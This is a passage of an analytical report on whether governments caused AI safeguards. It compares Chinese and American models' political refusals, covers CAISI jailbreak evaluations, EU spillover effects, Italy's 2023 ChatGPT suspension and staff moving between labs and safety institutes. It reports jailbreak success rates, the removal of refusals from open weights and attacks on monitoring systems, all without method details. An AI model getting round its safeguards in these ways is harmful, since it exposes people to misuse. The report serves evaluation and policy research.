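Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and some in 2025, and asked each question 100 times. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

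The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics that people can discuss openly in China. We would expect this if the rules caused the refusals, because weaker technology or more timid companies would have produced a gap on those topics too. When asked the same questions in English, models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese. But the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between countries, so censored Chinese training text is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

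ChatGLM allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect. The three later Chinese models refused 43% of the time on average, 33 points more than ChatGLM, while refusals by American models hardly changed. The Measures can't be credited with all 33 points, because the later models differ from one another by as much as 28 points, and a difference between companies could account for most of the gap. ChatGLM also already refused 10% of the time, which suggests that a Chinese developer had reasons to avoid politics before the Measures existed. China had been censoring the internet through private companies for decades, and that whole system surely has a larger effect than one regulation. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish a causal link.

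A newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared models' responses to the same political request in different settings rather than comparing countries. It changed only whether the request was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also reacted more to whether a request would help people act together than to whether it opposed the government. They were more likely to refuse to help mobilize people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

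Political scientists had already found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which often leaves criticism of the government online but removes posts that could help people organize. A company worried about its reputation with customers would have little reason to refuse help with a patriotic rally, or to refuse it at home and then help with the same rally abroad. This pattern is the best evidence that Chinese models' refusals reflect the state's concerns. It doesn't show how those concerns got into the models, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to separate the effects of regulation from those of training data or other choices by developers.

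Overall averages are much less informative. Liu and colleagues tested ten models and found that the gap in political refusals between Chinese and American developers depended on which models they included. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used material from Wikipedia, reports refusal rates from July to September 2025 of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% to 2.7% for DeepSeek. The two countries look alike on those figures. DeepSeek refused most often on sensitive Chinese topics, such as the persecution of intellectuals, and GPT-5 on politics and government. But a system that emulated ChatGPT also refused most often on Chinese topics, so even the topics a model refuses most don't reliably identify it as Chinese.

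The language of a test can also change the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. This could be because the company concentrated on the users its regulator cares about, or because the Chinese text used in training was censored.

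American models are also an imperfect comparison. Fortune (2026) reported research suggesting that China's control of information may also affect models built elsewhere, through the text they train on. If it has affected American models, comparing them with Chinese ones understates the Chinese state's influence.

### Refusing to help with weapons and hacking

The 2024 document has one sentence on the dangers most central to Western safety policies. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to focus on risks such as AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks names such weapons, and no question bank or pass mark is specifically about them, though the bans on promoting terrorism and on other illegal content could cover some requests. The 2025 standard omits the sentence about these dangers.

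If Chinese refusals simply followed the tests, Chinese models should refuse requests for help with weapons or hacking much less often. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 report from CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, seems to support this. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

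These numbers measure how well refusals hold up against someone trying to defeat them, not how often DeepSeek's model refused a plain harmful request. DeepSeek could have trained the model to refuse nearly all such requests and still have got 94%.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. CAISI was responding to a White House plan that required it to assess the models of "adversary" countries, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused CAISI of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that it had found no malicious code, backdoors or theft of data in the models. Hartford makes open models, so he has a stake in the argument. His point about backdoors is a fair reply to Lutnick, but it does not refute the jailbreak result. CAISI's own caveats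 are more relevant here, because it called the results preliminary and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported.

Newer tests give more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit for a software flaw but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

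In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, then Moonshot's latest model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This doesn't show whether American models had stricter safeguards, because the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their capabilities.

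Chinese models refused more than American models on the refusal questions in *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI for use in education. Some of these questions concern harms recognized in every country, and others concern harms specific to a region. Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on the refusal questions, and American models scored 39.5% to 50.4%. Models from both countries answered nearly all the harmless questions. On adversarial requests, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

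The Chinese refusal scores are close to or above the standard's pass mark of 95%. That may be a coincidence, since the questions differ, but we would expect such scores from companies that had trained their models for a test of plain requests. The standard has no separate pass mark for disguised requests. American developers have had no official refusal test to prepare for, and perhaps they have put more of their effort into resisting people determined to get around a safeguard.

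### Comparing a product with a component

CAISI tested the public American models in its GLM-5.2 study with all their safeguards, including separate filters that check requests about dangerous subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 without such filters, using downloaded weights on its own servers, and didn't test the service that Z.ai runs. This was reasonable for an agency that wanted to know what someone could do with the downloaded model, but it is a poor test of Chinese rules, which apply to a public service as a whole. TC260 told providers to screen what users type, with keywords and other filters, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material, but these measures aren't part of the downloaded weights.

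So part of the gap in answers about biology may come from the difference between closed and open release. American companies would face the same problem if they published their best models, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. Political refusals can also be removed. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model had denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while another model created from it said there was. Yet Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models were more likely to refuse when a request concerned China. Some of the restriction may therefore be in the weights, though their experiments can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters a provider adds.

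A fairer study would put the same requests, plain and disguised, to the public versions of ChatGPT and Z.ai's chatbot, with all their filters working, and then to downloaded models from both countries, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the Chinese services refused about as often as the American ones and only the downloaded models refused less often, the difference would come from how companies release their models.

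The countries' markets also differ. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so Chinese developers don't have to match its safeguards to win customers at home. But they compete with American companies for users abroad, where the Chinese assessment doesn't apply.

### Promises in China

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises about severe risks. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance, including a commitment to red-teaming. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework set warning levels for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

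No Chinese law required that framework, so a law wasn't necessary. But we can't conclude that Chinese institutions would have come up with the idea by themselves, because the laboratory's framework came after all twelve of the company policies that METR had listed, and the laboratory could read them all. A research institute also has less to lose than a company from promising to hold back a product.

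The Seoul commitments allow a more direct comparison, because companies in many countries made the same promise. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while twelve of the other seventeen had. If nationality made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of finding all three among the eight that hadn't published. With only three companies, this is no more than suggestive. Chinese developers may have had less to gain from publishing, because a framework mostly reassures Western customers and legislators, while their own regulator asks for something else. Nationality doesn't fully explain who published, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and only G42 did.

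### How much credit does the Chinese state deserve?

Comparing countries can show a great deal about political refusals. Their targets closely match the state's priorities, American models show little of the same pattern, and no commercial motive explains the refusals well. If the whole censorship system had never existed, most of them would probably not have appeared. The effect of the 2023 Measures alone is much harder to estimate, because the regulator could have applied the older rules to chatbots.

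GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with weapons or hacking, although the Chinese standards have no specific test for such refusals. Z.ai may have been applying the general bans on illegal content, copying American practice or protecting its business abroad. Each would produce the same refusals, and we can't tell them apart by comparing countries after ChatGPT became famous. To learn whether China would have developed these safeguards on its own, we would need to observe Chinese developers who had never seen an American chatbot refuse such requests.

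The Chinese state has the means to require refusals. It has a filing process, question banks that companies update every month and a regulator that checks the results, so it could easily add a bank of questions about biological weapons. In 2025 it could have turned its one sentence on weapons into a test, but the new standard left the sentence out. This omission is a reason to doubt that a state with the power to demand refusals will use that power against the most severe kinds of misuse. It doesn't prove indifference, since officials may be dealing with such risks through other channels.

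A future revision could provide better evidence. Suppose the authorities add a test on biological weapons but none on cyberattacks. If Chinese models then become much stricter about biology but stay the same on hacking, and American models don't change in the same way, the new test would be the most likely cause.

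## Do one jurisdiction's rules spoil the comparison with others?

Comparing Chinese chatbots with American ones makes sense only if Chinese rules don't affect the American chatbots. They mostly don't, because the 2023 Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, where ChatGPT isn't available. European rules can more easily change what Americans see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell to both Europeans and Americans.

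One jurisdiction's rules can spoil the comparison by also affecting the places it is compared with. Statisticians call this interference, or spillover. Suppose an EU rule leads a company to add a safeguard to its chatbot everywhere. The United States is then no longer an untreated comparison. Both places have the safeguard, so the rule appears to have achieved nothing. If only part of the effect spreads, the comparison misses only that part.

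Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If American politicians resisted AI regulation partly because they disliked Europe's, the European rules would have left the United States with fewer safeguards than it would have had without them. Comparing the two places would then overstate the rules' effect in Europe.

Before-and-after comparisons have a related problem because companies may change before a law applies, which researchers call anticipation. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 2024, but its duties apply in stages. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the bans on unacceptable uses applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from August 2025. A company that rewrote its testing procedures in 2024 to prepare would have the same procedures before and after August 2025, so the Act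 would again seem to have had no effect.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, were due in August 2026, but Loyens & Loeff expect them to apply only in 2027 or 2028. Anything companies did to prepare for the original date is an effect of rules not yet in force.

### How European rules reach other countries

The simplest way one jurisdiction's rules affect companies elsewhere is by applying to them directly. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critical article from a Washington think tank, points out that the Act binds providers anywhere whose models or systems reach users in the EU. It can also bind a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. An American company that changes its European service is obeying a law that applies to it, and its American customers may see no change.

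The Brussels effect, a term popularized by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of European rules to places where they don't legally apply. In its de facto form, a company follows the rules everywhere because it decides that one product for everyone is cheaper than two. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules. Both forms make the United States a poor comparison. Legal reach alone does not, as long as we compare what users in each place get.

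Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how likely each form was while the Act was still a draft. They gave five conditions that encourage companies to offer a single product:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it | Companies want to stay, and they have customers elsewhere who could get the European version |
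| EU rules are stricter than others | Otherwise there is nothing to spread |
| The EU can write and enforce workable rules | Companies can comply without great difficulty, and customers may take compliance as a mark of quality |
| Demand changes little if compliance makes a product dearer or worse | Companies don't abandon Europe, and they lose few customers by selling the compliant version elsewhere |
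| Separate versions are expensive | One version saves money |

Companies have mostly kept selling in Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI examined 375 language models and found that 11% reached the EU late or never, against 7% in Britain, as Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported. The researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. (Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so it isn't an untreated comparison either, and the four-point gap may understate the GDPR's effect.)

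The conditions that the rules be strict and workable have held less well. The EU has postponed many of the Act's duties, while California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of separate versions to vary, and it does, largely with how early in development the versions have to split. A company can show each country a different sign-up page for almost nothing, but training a second model with different refusals costs far more. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful wherever the company then sells it. So a rule about sign-up pages can easily affect only Europe, while a rule about testing before release will tend to have effects everywhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some companies have responded to EU rules by redesigning only their European services. *Is There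 Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged the effect less apparent in AI than it had been when the EU was regulating online shopping and social media.

Siegmann and Anderljung give four reasons why governments might copy the EU. They may think the rules are good, the EU may promote them in international bodies, local companies may already comply because they sell in Europe, and the EU may reward copying, for instance through trade rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to copy than the United States. Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" systems, as the EU's does, but the state replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers resemble the EU's rules on safety frameworks. But legislators in the EU, California and New York could all draw on what companies were already publishing,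 so the resemblance is weak evidence about who copied whom.

European ideas can also spread when other countries adopt an international agreement or technical standard that includes them, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* explains. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad looks more like governments learning from one another's experiments than like one government setting rules for everyone. If so, each side of the Atlantic influences the other, and neither can serve as an untreated comparison.

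### What citing the Act shows

In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of AI governance at 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based".

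That 47% is of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of these 205, or 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU, and roughly 34 of those were American.

The Act probably binds many of these 96 companies. Hajdari's article opens by claiming that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers any organization whose AI systems people use in the EU, even one with its head office in California. The American companies citing the Act were mostly technology and healthcare firms with significant European business, which we would expect the Act to bind. The 47% figure therefore reflects both the Act's legal reach and the Brussels effect.

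The data come from public disclosures and survey answers, as Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains in describing an earlier report from the same project. A company could also cite the Act in these without changing its practices, for example by adding a sentence about it to a policy it wrote years ago.

Non-EU companies that cited the Act were more likely than EU companies to have basics such as an AI strategy and board oversight. But a company with a large compliance department would probably have both anyway, and would also keep track of foreign laws. Practices that take more work were rare. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it.

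### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI looks like a better test. The EU published it in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. If signing made companies safer, Meta's safety practices should have fallen behind those of the companies that signed.

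But the Act's duties apply to Meta even though it refused to sign, and it has to show compliance in some other way, so it isn't an untreated company. Comparing Meta with the signers therefore estimates what signing added to the law, which could be close to zero even if the law itself has had a large effect.

Published safety frameworks are the easiest outcome to check, and they show no clear sign that signing the EU's code helped. Meta and xAI both published theirs in February 2025, months before the EU finished the code. Mistral signed the code but still had no public framework that December. xAI released a new version in August 2025, soon after it agreed to sign the safety chapter, but it had already promised in its February draft to revise the framework within three months. But these are only three companies, and signers report to the EU's AI Office, so they may have made improvements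 that the public can't see.

xAI's partial signature allows a sharper comparison. If signing constrains companies, xAI's safety work should have improved more than its openness about training data, and Meta should show no such pattern. But xAI chose which chapter to sign and may have picked the one closest to its existing plans. Researchers would also need a baseline from before November 2024, when the EU released the first draft, because companies could have started adapting to it then.

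On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. Meta and the signers all face enforcement, so if companies respond mainly to that, any gap between them should have narrowed. It could have narrowed before August, because companies had known the date for two years. Several large developers published fuller frameworks in 2026 and may have done so in anticipation. But American deadlines and the Hugging Face hack came within the same few months, so the date of a change can't show that the Commission's new powers caused it.

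### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The evidence is clearer when one regulator acts suddenly against one company. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

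Most of the detail about OpenAI's response comes from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision that records what the company told the regulator, and from Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary. OpenAI made eight main changes:

| Change | Where it applied | What OpenAI had before |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome-back screen with links to privacy information | Italy | Nothing similar |
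| Registered users confirm that they are at least 13 and, if under 18, have a parent's consent | Italy | Age rules in the terms of service, but no check |
| An outside company, Yoti, verifies users' ages | Italy | Nothing similar |
| Newspaper notices and an interview about how ChatGPT uses personal data | Italy | Nothing similar |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data and asking for its deletion | Europe | A simpler opt-out, for users' own chats |
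| Privacy notice gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training | Europe, in practice, since the term comes from the GDPR | A more general mention, from 14 March |
| Page on how personal data is used in training, and privacy links before sign-up | Everyone, at least in part | Research papers and a privacy policy that was harder to find |
| Switch that turns off chat history and keeps chats out of training | Everyone | Opt-out on request from launch, and an online form from February 2023 |

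A change made for all users is easily mistaken for one made only for Europeans. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced that the ability to turn off training was going to all users, but Lewis Silkin described it as a feature for European users, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* described an opt-out for all Europeans. The Garante's statement, which ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes, mentioned that some of the new information had also gone to people outside Europe.

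The regulator almost certainly caused the changes that applied only in Italy. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to verify users' ages in Italy but not in Spain. The Garante found that the company had committed to considering age verification only after the April order. OpenAI replied that no law required such checks and that it had chosen to comply voluntarily, but even if so, it was responding to the order.

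The Garante required the tools for objecting and correcting data "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so the European changes went further than it had demanded. But the same privacy law applied across the EU, and European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI could expect similar orders elsewhere. The Garante probably brought these changes forward, but it is less clear that they would never have come without it. OpenAI told the regulator that it had begun documenting its legal basis on 11 January 2023, and a draft of that document is dated 24 February, more than a month before the suspension.

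The switch is the hardest to attribute. OpenAI announced it on 25 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). That was two weeks after the order and three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, which suggests a connection. But OpenAI described the switch as an easier version of its existing opt-out, and in the same post it promised a subscription for businesses whose data it wouldn't train on by default. So customers who cared about privacy were another reason to build it. Perhaps OpenAI would have released something similar later in 2023, and the order sped it up. Comparing Italy with the United States can't help, because Americans got the switch too.

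None of the nine conditions concerned refusal training or red-teaming, which OpenAI told the Garante it had been doing before the suspension. The Italian case is therefore evidence mainly about privacy and age checks. A court in Rome annulled the Garante's later €15 million fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The annulment concerns whether the Garante was entitled to impose the fine, not whether its 2023 order changed ChatGPT.

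### Working around interference

A regulator's effect is easiest to detect in features that differ by region. If a company offers a safeguard in only one jurisdiction, spillover hasn't hidden the effect, and few other explanations fit. Researchers could open accounts with the main chatbots in several countries every few months and record what differs. They would miss any safeguard that a company offers everywhere, so they would learn little about pre-release testing or refusals trained into a model.

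Rollout dates can help with global safeguards. If a safeguard reaches Europe in March and the United States in September, the company probably built it for Europe first. If it reaches both on the same day, researchers can still check whether it came between a regulator's order and the deadline, as OpenAI's switch did. When companies can see a rule coming, researchers should examine the period from the first public draft, rather than from the date the rule takes effect. Companies without European customers would also make a better comparison than the United States as a whole, though few leading developers have no European customers.

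When it is unclear how much a rule affected other jurisdictions, researchers can still give upper and lower bounds for its effect at home. Suppose that after a new EU rule, the share of chatbots with a certain safeguard rises by 40 percentage points in Europe and 30 in the United States (both numbers are invented), and that without the rule it would have risen equally in both places. If the rule had no effect in the United States, its effect in Europe was 40 − 30 = 10 points. If it caused the whole American rise, the share would not have changed in either place without it, so its effect in Europe was all 40 points. The true effect lies between 10 and 40 points, unless the rule made American companies less likely to adopt the safeguard or the share would have fallen without it.

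In the Italian case, the four changes that applied only in Italy are a reasonable lower bound on what the Garante caused, and all eight are an upper bound. OpenAI's product plans from before 30 March 2023 could narrow this range, because they would show whether the company was already building the switch. Counting the changes gives a welcome screen the same weight as an identity check, so it is better to list them than to report only the number.

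## What if the same people moved between companies and governments?

Safeguards can spread through staff who change jobs as well as through rules. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls advising on the wording of the Seoul commitments in his first few days there. Both of his former employers signed them a month later. The British and South Korean governments asked for the commitments, but Irving helped get the technical details right after years of working at two of the companies that signed.

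If a company and a government institute adopt the same practice because the same person brought it to both, they aren't two independent cases, and asking whether government or industry was responsible may have no clean answer. Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence is left. If the decisions of n organizations all have the same correlation r with one another, their average tells us about as much as

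n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases would. With four organizations and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that is 1.6 cases.

### Who moved

People have moved in both directions, and some have moved more than once.

| Person | Earlier roles | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024; on the OpenAI Foundation's board by September 2026 |
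| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind until December 2023 | UK institute from April 2024; co-founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Governance roles at OpenAI, 2021–2023 | UK institute, where Leung became chief technology officer; also the Prime Minister's AI adviser from August 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025; then Anthropic |
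| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic | Chosen to direct the US institute's successor, CAISI, in April 2026, and removed within days |
| Tino Cuéllar | Co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from January 2026, then an employee |

Christiano's roles appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* and in an OpenAI Foundation announcement. Cuéllar's roles appear in an Anthropic announcement. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) gives Leung's dates at OpenAI. TIME covered Kelly's appointment, Insurance Journal (2025) covered her departure, and a biography on Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* page mentions her job at Anthropic.

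Non-profits are part of the same job market. METR began as a project at ARC, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a former xAI leader its president and hired a former acting Secretary of Commerce to help run its new institute.

### What a hire can mean

A new employee may bring a technique. Christiano launched the project that became METR before the US institute hired him to design and run tests of frontier models. If few people knew how to do this, the institute's tests would have come later or been worse without him.

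An employee who changes jobs may also bring relationships with former colleagues. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, and someone who used to work there may find it easier to get. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy and procedure, so the loss was probably the value of the connection. A similar study of AI would check whether an institute's access to a company's models got worse when its contacts left the company, but there are too few institutes to expect a precise answer.

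Or the organization may have already decided what to do and needed someone to do it. If so, someone else would have filled the job, and the person's effect is only the difference between what they did and what the next candidate would have done. President Biden had directed the creation of the US institute before it hired Christiano, and the UK government was recruiting technical experts "at start-up speed" in 2023.

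That difference could still be large. Computer Weekly reported that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute in November 2023, admitted it couldn't match company pay. Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote in its *third progress report* (2024) that one potential recruit told the taskforce's organizers in July 2023 that they might never get someone like Irving.

### Testing Irving's move

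The easiest check is whether the practice began before the person arrived. Irving's work at the institute can't be why it began testing models. Hogarth's report of 5 February 2024 announced both that Irving was joining and that the institute had begun testing models before their release, but Irving didn't start for another two months. The institute had been evaluating advanced models since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (the institute changed its name in 2025).

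Irving probably didn't secure the companies' cooperation either. Nine of them had agreed in November 2023, while he was still at DeepMind, to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

He has a better claim to credit for the institute's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute started a team for them shortly after he arrived, and they took up about 80% of his technical advising at first. We would expect this whether he brought the idea with him or the institute already wanted safety cases and hired him to work on them. Only the institute's plans from before the hire could distinguish the two.

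The dates rule out Irving as the person who started the tests, but not everyone else who had worked at a company. The Taskforce had announced Leung's move from OpenAI before it became the institute. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals, the project that became METR, among the Taskforce's first partners. Christiano's ideas could therefore have reached the British government through ARC Evals before he worked for any government. A study that tracked only changes of employer would miss this route.

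A second test is whether organizations that made no such hires adopted the practice anyway. Two periods at the US institute come close, but neither shows what an institute would do without anyone from a company. In the first, the institute was led by Kelly, who came from the White House rather than an AI company, and it reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. But Christiano was its head of AI safety for most of her tenure. In the second, the summer of 2026, CAISI went on testing models after the government had removed Burns, but Christiano was still an adviser.

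Other countries might offer a comparison. Several have institutes in an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, which met in Seoul in July 2026. Researchers could use staff biographies to find out which institutes had employed people from AI companies, then compare when each institute first tested a model and whether it got access before release. They would still have to account for what the institutes had learned from one another.

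The third test is whether the practice survived the person's departure. Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving, and the AI Security Institute now lists him as its former chief scientist. In July the institute published more test results, including an evaluation of Kimi K3 conducted with CAISI and lessons from attacking the systems companies use to monitor their own models. Testing has therefore continued without him in charge, though he planned to stay on as an adviser.

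The institute's research on alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) seems to depend more on particular people. Two members of its Alignment Team co-founded Resolution with Irving, and more of the institute's researchers joined them. The team had run a £30 million research fund. The fund's website was still online in August, but it could have stayed up after the people who did the work left.

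If a safeguard survives after the person who introduced it leaves, that is weak evidence that it would have emerged without them. Their colleagues may continue a practice they might never have started themselves. The person who left may also still be advising them. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) used patent citations to study inventors who had moved away, and found that about 50% more knowledge flowed from them to the places they had left than if they had never lived there.

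The institute hired Irving because of plans it already had. He deserves little credit for starting the tests, possibly a lot for the safety case work, and some for the wording of the Seoul commitments, though another expert could perhaps have checked that wording.

### Expertise or capture?

Supporters of these moves argue that governments can't oversee AI without people who understand it. According to the AI Safety Institute's *fourth progress report* (2024), the British department responsible had a single AI researcher in June 2023, and less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute measured its progress mainly by its team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had reached 168 by January 2024. Much of that experience probably came from companies, because they built most of the frontier models.

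Critics worry about capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. This can happen without corruption. Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that view a mistake and blames his "AI lab blinders". An institute full of people with the same background could share blind spots that nobody there would notice. Critics also worry that officials might go easy on companies they hope to work for. People raise this concern about Kelly because she later joined one of the two companies whose models her institute had arranged to test, though the move doesn't show that she went easy on it.

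Studies of other agencies support both views. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), which studied 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases at the US financial regulator, found results that mostly fitted the idea that lawyers enforce the law more aggressively to show future employers their skill, with signs of the opposite in some groups. The difference makes sense if law firms want to hire formidable opponents, while patent applicants just want patents. AI testers could face either incentive, depending on whether companies value their skill at finding problems or their willingness to overlook them.

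Industry capture also affects the counterfactual. An institute that is lenient with companies still tests models, so a study that measures only whether testing occurred would count a weakened safeguard as a full one.

Keeping industry people out also has drawbacks. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, and explained only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post, whose account MeriTalk repeats, reported that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic. Fall resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and no permanent director has replaced him.

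The change also did not make the center independent. By August, Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports, and officials have since been told to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Critics fear that politics could now alter its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

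Because of his conflict of interest, Christiano has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the center from one kind of bias, but it also deprives the center of the expertise the government first hired him for. His withdrawal would also be a good departure test if the center still published enough for outsiders to see whether its evaluations had changed.

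### Organization, person or network?

Who seems responsible for the spread of outside testing to METR, the UK institute and the US institute depends on what we count. If we count organizations, governments seem to deserve most of the credit, because two of the three belong to them. If we count people by their previous employer, industry seems to deserve most of it, because former OpenAI employees had important roles at all three. If we treat those former colleagues as one network, outside testing may have spread to all three from a single source.

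The second count is the most misleading, because OpenAI employed these people but didn't decide that they should leave and test models elsewhere. Christiano set up his testing project after leaving, and Leung has a doctorate in AI governance. They may have joined OpenAI because they already cared about safety, in which case the company attracted their expertise more than it created it.

Counting people also gives more weight to those with famous former employers. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only AI researcher in the British department in June 2023, helped Hogarth make the Taskforce's first hires. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who became the institute's director in August 2026, played a key role in setting it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Removing either might have changed more than removing Irving.

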